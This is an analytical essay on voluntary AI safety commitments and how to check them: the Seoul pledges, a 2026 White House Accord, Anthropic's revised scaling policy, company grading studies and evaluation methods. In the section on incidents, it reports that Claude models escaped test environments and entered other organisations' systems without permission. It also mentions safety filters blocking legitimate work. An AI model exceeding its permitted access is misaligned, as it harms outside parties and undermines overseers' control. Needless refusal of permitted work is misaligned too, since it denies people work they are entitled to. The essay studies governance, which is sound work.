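The Partnership on AI asks supporters of its framework on *synthetic media*, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered, to publish case studies explaining how they applied it. It launched the framework in February 2023 with ten supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. The first collection, in 2024, contained 11 case studies.

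BBC producers making a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous gave the people they interviewed synthetic faces instead of blurring them, which kept them anonymous but let viewers see their expressions. The Canadian broadcaster CBC said it had considered using AI to conceal a news source's identity and decided against it. Seeing how reasonable editors reached different answers to a similar question is more useful to a third broadcaster than a general statement in favour of transparency.

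A case study is stronger evidence than an endorsement because the organisation has to describe something it did. But the organisation picks the case, and few will pick one that embarrasses them. One well-handled documentary reveals little about how a broadcaster treats the rest of its output. The Partnership could learn more by choosing the cases itself, for example by asking every supporter how it handled its last complaint about a deepfake.

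### Signatures in Seoul and in China

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories listed in the British government's announcement, reprinted by FE News, include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

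Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk becomes "intolerable", and how the company would keep risks below that threshold. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, a year after the deadline. By that count, at least four of the 16 first signatories had none. The number is probably six, because the 12 usually include Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which were not first signatories.

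The Seoul promise did not prompt all ten of the other frameworks. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its new policy. The promise may have brought about the remaining seven or so, or at least brought them forward. It worked as well as it did partly because it named a document and a date, so anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, since each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

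In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test and red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. These promises are mostly about company practices, and less about when a company should refuse to release a model. It is also hard to attribute any particular change to them, because Chinese regulators already require a security assessment before many generative AI services open to the public.

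Several of the same companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, contributed to the World Internet Conference's report of November 2026. The report recommends coordinated verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time. It doesn't represent any institution's position, so the companies contributed without endorsing that recommendation.

### The White House Accord

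The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most senior signatories of any of these texts. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceX and its AI division, xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence that same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

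The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of "controls and audits" in full:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
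2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks have a similar arrangement, in which a bank's own controls, its internal auditors, an outside auditor and the board's audit committee check one another. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which is much of what the Frontier Model Forum already does for four of them.

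The Accord has no penalties for companies that ignore it, no agency to supervise compliance and no government certificate, according to Mondaq's legal analysis. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anybody outside the company will see the results.

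A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump created on 4 October. Investors can also sue a company that misleads them. A company that announced an audit and never held one would therefore be taking a legal risk. But that risk would arise only from false statements, and a company that says very little about its audit can't easily be accused of deception.

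For two months the Accord had no timetable. After members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced several dates, which CNA (2026) lists. Some of these dates are less than four weeks away. The table shows what an outsider could verify at each date.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could verify | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
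| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team's head and that person's superior | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and other business with the company, if either party discloses them | What the auditor may examine, and who reads the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls on alignment and on models' access to other systems | Whether the announcement appeared, and how specific it is | Whether the controls work |
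| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | The standards themselves, if the company publishes them | Whether they require anything the company wasn't already doing |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | That the committee met, and who sits on it | What it heard and decided |

The process for controls is the only item in the White House's summary that includes a promise to announce anything. For the other four, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. The six companies could remove most of the doubt on 1 January by each publishing a paragraph with the auditor's name, the date of the contract and the systems it covers.

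The timing is also odd. The auditors start in December, but the standards they are supposed to check against aren't due until the end of January, so for a month an auditor may have little to measure the company by. The auditor might help write the standards in that time, but it would then be judging its own work. The auditor's task has also shifted slightly. Under the Accord it assesses whether the company's controls work, whereas the White House now describes it as monitoring "model safety". These tasks differ because every control could work as designed while the model is still dangerous in a way that nobody designed a control for.

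The task force may provide the first official account of the results. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from 4 October, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the last of the companies' dates.

The Accord is less new than the ceremony suggested. Of the six companies, all except Musk's had already made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, including internal and external security testing, and all except Nvidia had signed the Seoul commitments. The Accord adds the board committee, an auditor for the controls and, since December, a set of dates. But it is weaker in one respect, because it has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks a company can't control.

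The Biden commitments also show that a promise to a government can weaken when the government changes. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that declined to comment may still have kept their practices. By then, companies had made progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content, but less on publicly reporting what their systems could do. In the Accord, the six companies call the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required", so they may keep them under a later administration if their boards have taken that wording seriously.

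### What moves companies to adopt

Incidents seem to have shaped the Accord directly. Infosecurity Magazine points out that its clause about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. In four of them, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An incident makes the danger easier to explain to a board and gives every company in the industry a reason to show that it is doing something. It also focuses attention on the most recent accident. The Accord, for example, covers unintended hacking in some detail but doesn't mention theft of model weights.

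*Customers* can make a developer more or less willing to adopt a proposal. A bank or hospital that buys a model may want evidence of testing, and a shared standard lets the developer answer all such customers with one document. But customers also complain when a safeguard gets in their way, as Anthropic's filters did when they blocked legitimate work, and some will leave if a rival's filters are looser. A developer is therefore more likely to adopt measures that customers can see and that don't inconvenience them, such as an audit certificate, than ones that make the product more annoying to use.

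*Insurers* could be stricter than either. Those that cover cyberattacks commonly ask whether a client uses multi-factor authentication, and may charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. They could ask an AI developer for an external audit in the same way. But a rare disaster with no history of claims would be harder to price, and the largest developers can afford to go without cover for many losses. So insurers will probably have more influence over the businesses that use AI models than over the few companies that train them.

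A company's rivals can also influence what it adopts. Anthropic credits its framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. Its current policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy that clause, which would let one company's improvement spread without a joint agreement.

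Laws have the clearest effect because they can make voluntary commitments binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice also call for frameworks, so the kind of framework Anthropic first adopted voluntarily in 2023 is now largely compulsory.

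But the California law leaves most of the document's content to the company. Because a developer can be penalised for breaking its own rules, demanding rules carry more legal risk than modest ones. This gives lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and states that its voluntary policy isn't meant to address every obligation. Keeping the two separate is reasonable, since laws differ between places and the voluntary policy concentrates on the worst risks. But it may also mean that regulators can enforce the less ambitious document more easily than the more ambitious one.

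Adoption in turn makes laws easier to pass. Karnofsky observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and are much readier to require what developers already do. Companies sometimes ask for such laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). One national rule is convenient for a company that would otherwise follow several, but it would also bind competitors that never joined a coordination body. A working group that wants its proposal to become law should therefore try to get two or three members to practise it first, even on a small scale.

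### How Anthropic undid a commitment

Anthropic had gone further than almost any other company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of its kind, and it had an official in charge and defined safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks at an acceptable level. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause even if no other company did.

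On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards. Stronger ones, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

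Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some future safeguards were beyond the ability of any single company. A RAND study, for instance, had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The company argues that if it paused while less careful developers went on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

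Karnofsky puts more weight on a fault in the old policy's design. Employees knew that declaring a model to be over the next threshold might force the company to stop, with little benefit to the public if nobody else stopped. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The more severe the consequence a company attaches to a test result, the more reason its own testers have to avoid that result. This is as much a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model is over the threshold as it is to make the consequence less severe.

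The company's shorter explanation to the press cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Karnofsky, by contrast, writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that the change was mainly meant to correct mistakes. Both accounts can be true. The commitment might return once rivals made the same one if competition was the main cause, but it shouldn't return in its old form if the design was at fault.

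Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it persuades itself that the benefits exceed the risks. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

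In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that it uses only internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and grades its own progress toward them. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing out that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outsiders learn more from these measures than they did from the old policy. But the measures don't replace a promise to stop, because a company can publish a frank report on a dangerous model and release the model anyway.

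The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul, where it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. Anthropic's own framework had turned that promise into a rule. The company is still a signatory, but the rule is now much weaker. Anyone who tracks which companies have adopted a proposal should record the version and date of the policy that implements it, and check regularly for changes. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between the end of February and July 2026.

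Other companies can withdraw in the same way, usually with as little warning. Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old version might learn of the change only that day. A coordination body could ask its members for 60 days' notice before they weaken anything they have adopted jointly. This wouldn't stop a member from leaving, but it would give the others time to object or to offer the assurance that the member needed to keep its promise. For legal reasons, the notice would have to cover safeguards and not release dates.

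## Checking whether members kept their word

Judging whether a joint safety project worked means answering four separate questions: whether the members say they complied, whether there is evidence that they did, whether the risk fell, and whether the coordination body caused the change. The table applies these questions to the previous section's hypothetical promise that members will fix any critical jailbreak within 14 days.

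| Question | What would help to answer it | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do members say they complied? | A statement from each company | Saying yes costs nothing |
| Is there evidence that they did? | A log of repair dates that an outsider has checked | A company may avoid the deadline by calling a jailbreak less than critical |
| Did the risk fall? | Outside testers need longer to get dangerous help from the models | The models may have become more dangerous in the meantime |
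| Did the body cause it? | A comparison with similar companies outside the body | A new law or a recent accident may have moved the members |

Three recent efforts to grade AI companies mostly check whether there is evidence of compliance. None measures whether a coordination body made a difference, though their scores are some of the best available data for trying to do so.

### The White House commitments of 2023

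In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. A year after the first signatures, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the original seven what they had done, and six replied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for documents that would support such answers.

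The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text, and set a rule for what counted as enough to meet each one. For example, a company got the point for "empowering trust and safety teams" if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

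The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If each gave a point about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on half the cases by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.51, a little below the usual threshold for good agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments, so a different team could reasonably have reached somewhat different scores.

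The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
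| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and higher in the detailed table, entirely because Palantir has full marks in the table and none in the abstract. At least ten of the 16 companies got no points in either version.

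The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to the rubric, which automatically gave full marks to companies with no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies also got a point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to the consortium that NIST now runs and the point didn't require active participation.

Wang and colleagues sometimes rejected a company's own account. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers credited this as public reporting instead, because they counted only information shared beyond what a company published as meeting that commitment. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but it got no point for this because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

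A zero means only that the researchers found too little evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments. The scores therefore don't show that companies kept about half their promises. The commitments also covered less than most readers assumed. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore argue that it had promised nothing about the products it was already selling.

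### Twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what 12 companies have promised in their own safety policies. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage risks from AI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving a phrase like "we may consider" less credit than "we will".

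Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. For example, if company A scored 80% on audits and 0% on staff training, and company B scored the reverse, each would average 40%, but a company that copied A on audits and B on training would score 80%. The same calculation for the 12 real frameworks gives 54%, three times the median.

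| Area | Median | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

This is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, because each one has already been made by at least one competitor. Governance has the most room for improvement, and improving it needs no new science. For example, G42 promises a yearly external audit, and OpenAI lets its board reverse management's safety decisions. Risk analysis is harder to improve, since even the best commitments in the industry score only 39%. But the 54% covers only written commitments, and some companies may not be keeping theirs.

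SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

Comparing versions of a document also reveals changes that a list of signatories would miss. One version of Google DeepMind's document had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates". In February 2025 xAI planned to have outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams more information. Neither company gave a clear reason. The changes make it harder to notice if either company's practices weaken, though they may not mean that this has happened.

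### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of the three efforts is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

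Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Experts who choose the weights themselves can give a serious failure more importance than a fixed formula would. This also makes the grades harder to check, and because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot calculate how far the experts agreed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. Some of that fall may come from changes made in the same period, when the institute added indicators on military use and major incidents and one new expert joined the panel.

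Some indicators don't concern whether a company kept its promises. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company can disagree with that call and still honour all its commitments.

Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights. It said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that openly available models are a check on a few companies' power to decide what is safe. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and this is very hard to prevent once they have the weights. But a company that publishes weights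 can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has none. Alibaba also releases open models, and it scored 0.87 on the Index's 4.3-point scale, compared with 0.33 for Mistral.

Axios also pointed out that several of the experts are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Sceptics might have given different grades, especially for preparations against losing control of AI, where no company did better than a D+. The institute could invite a few sceptics onto the panel and publish their grades separately.

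Four companies appear in all three efforts.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (or Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every assessment, so their position is less likely to depend on one team's method. But the assessments aren't fully independent, because they all rely heavily on company documents and the Index uses SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks. The level of a score also means little by itself. Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% could describe the same conduct, because one team gave full credit for minimal evidence and the other compared the company with a nuclear power station.

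### Building a rubric by hand

A *rubric* is a list of scored criteria. To build one, an evaluator turns each promise into something a person can check, decides what evidence is enough, and chooses how much each item counts. The invented company below made five commitments, and for each one it gets 1 point for good public evidence, 0.5 for partial evidence and 0 for none.

| Commitment | Score | Equal weights | Points | Weights by harm prevented | Points |
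|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Report test results with each release | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Let outsiders test before release | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Repair critical jailbreaks within 14 days | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **60** | **100** | **45** |

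With a pass mark of 50, the company passes under equal weights and fails under the others, although its conduct and the evidence are the same. Equal weights assume that publishing a framework prevents as much harm as stopping a thief from taking the model, so they are not neutral. Weighting by harm depends on an estimate of that harm, which may be wrong.

Whether indicators or commitments count equally also affects rankings in real data. Wang and colleagues counted all 30 indicators equally in their main ranking, so the commitment on public reporting, with seven indicators, counted more than twice as much as the one on protecting model weights, with three. Google led Microsoft 77% to 73%. If the eight commitments count equally instead, Microsoft leads 74% to 72%, and the average for all 16 companies falls from 53% to 49%.

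An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any scores, since it is easy to justify whatever weighting suits a favoured company. Publishing the total under a second weighting also helps. If the ranking changes, readers know not to rely on it much.

Items that don't apply to a company need their own scoring rule. The White House study gave full marks for them, which raised the scores of companies with no image models. Leaving those items out and dividing by the remaining weight would have avoided this. Unknown items need a different rule. The company in the example got 0 for protecting its model weights because it had published nothing on the subject. If the evaluator treats that score as unknown, the company's total is between 60 and 80 under equal scoring weights, and between 45 and 75 under the others. These wide ranges are less striking than a single score, but they reflect what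 the evaluator knows.

### What counting disclosures rewards

Suppose an auditor with full access then inspects the same company. The auditor finds that the company protects its weights very well but had kept quiet about this to avoid helping thieves, so its score for weight security rises from 0 to 1. The company's test reports had left out the worst results, so its score for reporting falls from 1 to 0.5. Its jailbreak repairs had taken a month despite a well-written policy, so its score for those repairs falls from 0.5 to 0.

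Correcting the three wrong scores out of five leaves the total at 60 under equal weights, but raises it from 45 to 57.5 when the scores are weighted by harm. When scored from public documents, the company had lost points for secrecy that protected people and gained points for describing repairs it hadn't made on time.

All three grading efforts have this weakness, and the people behind them say so. Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate a company that does good work without documenting it and overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

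Security concerns justify less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and Microsoft and OpenAI described secure environments for working with model weights, all without giving details that would help a thief. Wang and colleagues conclude that other companies could probably disclose more without weakening security. They also praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done on each, which saves evaluators from searching through hundreds of documents.

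When details of a company's controls must stay secret, an external auditor can inspect the controls and publish only a yes or no for each one. Readers then have to trust the auditor, so the coordination body should also publish who pays the auditor and what access the auditor had. Without such an inspection, the cheapest way for a company to raise its score is to write better descriptions of its controls.

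### Whether the risk fell

A company can keep every promise without making anyone safer. It might fix every jailbreak it rates critical in ten days while attackers move on to ones it rates medium. Stelling and colleagues note that a framework can score well for having a threshold even if a dangerous model would fall below it.

Counting disasters doesn't help much either, because the worst ones are so rare that several years can pass without one even if the risk is fairly high. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but the count depends on what share of them companies report, so a body that persuades its members to report more can look worse as a result. Suppose members report 20 incidents one year and 30 the next. If they reported a quarter of all incidents in the first year and half in the second, the true number fell from 80 to 60 while the published number rose by 50%.

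Direct tests of the models come closer to measuring risk. The "current harms" area of the AI Safety Index includes several benchmarks of model behavior, along with items such as major incidents and military use. Its grades differ noticeably from those for paperwork. Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and a C− for its framework, but only a D− for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed on risk assessment but got a C− for current harms. Good documents and well-behaved models evidently don't always go together, although the mixture of items makes it hard to say why.

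The Future of Life Institute treats the benchmarks as a minimum, because they miss harms such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. The benchmarks also provide little information about catastrophic misuse. To measure that risk, a coordination body could have the same outside team attack members' models every six months and record how many hours it takes to get dangerous help. The team should also measure how useful the help is, because a far more capable model may pose a greater overall risk even if its safeguards take twice as long to break.

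### Whether the body made the difference

Even a clear improvement might have happened without the body. Researchers usually check this by comparing the change among members with the change among similar non-members over the same period, which economists call *difference in differences*. In this invented example, a body recommends that outsiders test every model before release. There are six members and six non-members, each releasing five models a year.

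| | Releases with outside tests, year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | +40 points |
| Non-members | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | +20 points |

Members improved by 40 points and non-members by 20, so the body's estimated effect is 40 − 20 = 20 points. This estimate is correct only if members would also have improved by 20 points without the body. Comparing only the "after" figures would give an effect of 40 points, but half of that gap existed before the body did anything. Looking only at the members' improvement would also give 40 points, because it leaves out the improvement among non-members.

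With so few companies, a single one can change the result. Suppose one member went from no outside tests to outside tests of all five of its releases because it had just lost a lawsuit. Without that company, the members' share of releases tested rises from 12 of 25 (48%) to 19 of 25 (76%), or 28 points, and the estimated effect falls from 20 points to 8. Counting 60 releases a year makes the sample look larger than it is, since each company probably makes one decision about outside testing and applies it to all of its models.

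*Self-selection* is a problem because companies that already plan to do more testing are more likely to want to join. The Frontier Model Forum adds to this by admitting only companies that have published guidelines on managing risks. If the members in the example would have improved by 35 points anyway, the body contributed only 5. An evaluator can check whether the future members were already improving faster in earlier years, but this industry has few earlier years to check.

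*New laws* can produce the same pattern. The rules on frameworks in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 apply mostly to the largest developers, which are also the most likely to belong to the Forum. If a law raised outside testing by 15 points among members and by 5 among smaller non-members, it would account for 10 of the 20 points. The evaluator could focus on practices that the body recommends but no law mentions.

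Comparing members with non-members can also understate a body's effect. The Forum publishes most of its guidance, so non-members can follow it too. If following it helps them improve, subtracting their improvement from the members' hides some of the Forum's effect.

A body could get better evidence by introducing a proposal in stages. It might draw lots to choose three of its six member companies to start, then add the others six months later. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so the chance of all three early companies improving more than all three late ones by luck would be 1 in 20. This is about as strong as evidence from six companies can be. It would be wrong to delay an urgent warning for an experiment, but few would object to staggering a new reporting format.

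A careful history of each company is probably more useful than statistics. An evaluator could ask who proposed a rule change, when, and what document they cited. An internal memo that quotes a working group's text and predates the relevant law would be good evidence that the body influenced the change, while a memo that cites only the law would count against that.

### The Forum's part in the spread of frameworks

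In the *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole writes that the Frontier Model Forum has "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The available scores seem at first to support this, since the Forum's members did better than non-members in all three grading efforts.

| | Forum members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, average | 74% (6 companies) | 41% (10 companies) |
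| Safety frameworks, average | 24% (6 companies) | 14% (6 companies) |
| AI Safety Index, average on a 4.3-point scale | 2.07 (4 companies) | 0.64 (5 companies) |

But there are no scores from before the companies joined to compare these with. Six of the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments in July 2023 are now Forum members, so an evaluator can hardly separate the effect of membership from that of early enthusiasm. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Members are also mostly richer than non-members and have larger safety teams. The White House study gave members a point for belonging to the Forum, as a place where companies share information on risks, but removing that indicator only narrows the gap from 34 points to about 32.

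The order of events is a bigger problem for the Forum's claim. In an April 2025 post, the Frontier Model Forum traces the idea of such frameworks to September 2023, when METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote about them and Anthropic published the first one. The Forum had no director until that October. By the time of the post, 12 companies had published frameworks, and six of them weren't members. The post introduced the first of the Forum's technical reports on putting frameworks into practice, so those reports can't have led the 12 companies to publish theirs. The Forum's members did pioneer frameworks, but that doesn't show that the Forum did.

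The commitments that companies signed in Seoul allow a rough comparison between Forum members and other companies. Thirteen of the 16 original signatories had no framework when they signed. Of those 13, all three Forum members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) later published one, compared with four of the ten others. If membership made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three members were among the seven companies that published. Amazon and Meta also joined the Forum the same month they signed, so even a real difference could be due to whatever led them to do both.

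The Forum more plausibly influenced the frameworks' content, such as the similar thresholds for biological weapons that all six members had by May 2025. The Forum's brief on those thresholds came after the frameworks, but its earlier working-group meetings may have shaped the wording. To find out, someone would have to compare drafts from before and after the meetings, and check whether non-members such as G42 and Nvidia arrived at the same wording without attending.

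According to the Future of Life Institute, four Forum members (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain dangers. This doesn't show that members behave worse than other companies, since companies that never made such a pledge had none to weaken. But because members can weaken their pledges after publishing them, the number of published frameworks is a poor measure of the Forum's success.

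The people who grade companies face the same problem when they claim influence. The Future of Life Institute hopes its Index will put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and mentioned that more than half of them had answered it. But answering a survey is a small step, and xAI, which had answered before, did not answer this time.

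### What a body could publish about itself

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum lists its briefs, grants and revenue, but not which members follow its recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have "successfully shared" information, without defining success. A body that wanted outsiders to be able to judge its work could publish:

- what each member was doing before a working group started, with the same information for a few similar non-members
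- which members have adopted each recommendation, in which document and on what date, and which have declined
- the wording of members' rules before and after, with each member's explanation of what prompted the change
- an external auditor's findings on practices too sensitive to describe, marked "yes", "no" or "not examined"
- one measure of risk that the body chose in advance, such as the hours an outside team needs to defeat members' safeguards
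- recommendations that no member adopted, and promises that members later weakened

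## Giving a body power over its members

A coordination body can persuade a willing member with good evidence and some assurance about what the other members will do. A member that expects to gain from breaking a rule needs a stronger reason to keep it. The body must be able to discover the breach and penalise it, and the member must lose something by resigning. A public regulator can help with all of this, mostly by increasing what a member loses if it resigns.

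Suppose a developer would gain an amount *G* by skipping a required test. The body catches it with probability *p* and fines it *F*, but the developer can resign instead of paying, at a cost of *L*. Once caught, it will choose whichever is cheaper, so keeping the rule pays only if

*p* × min(*F*, *L*) > *G*

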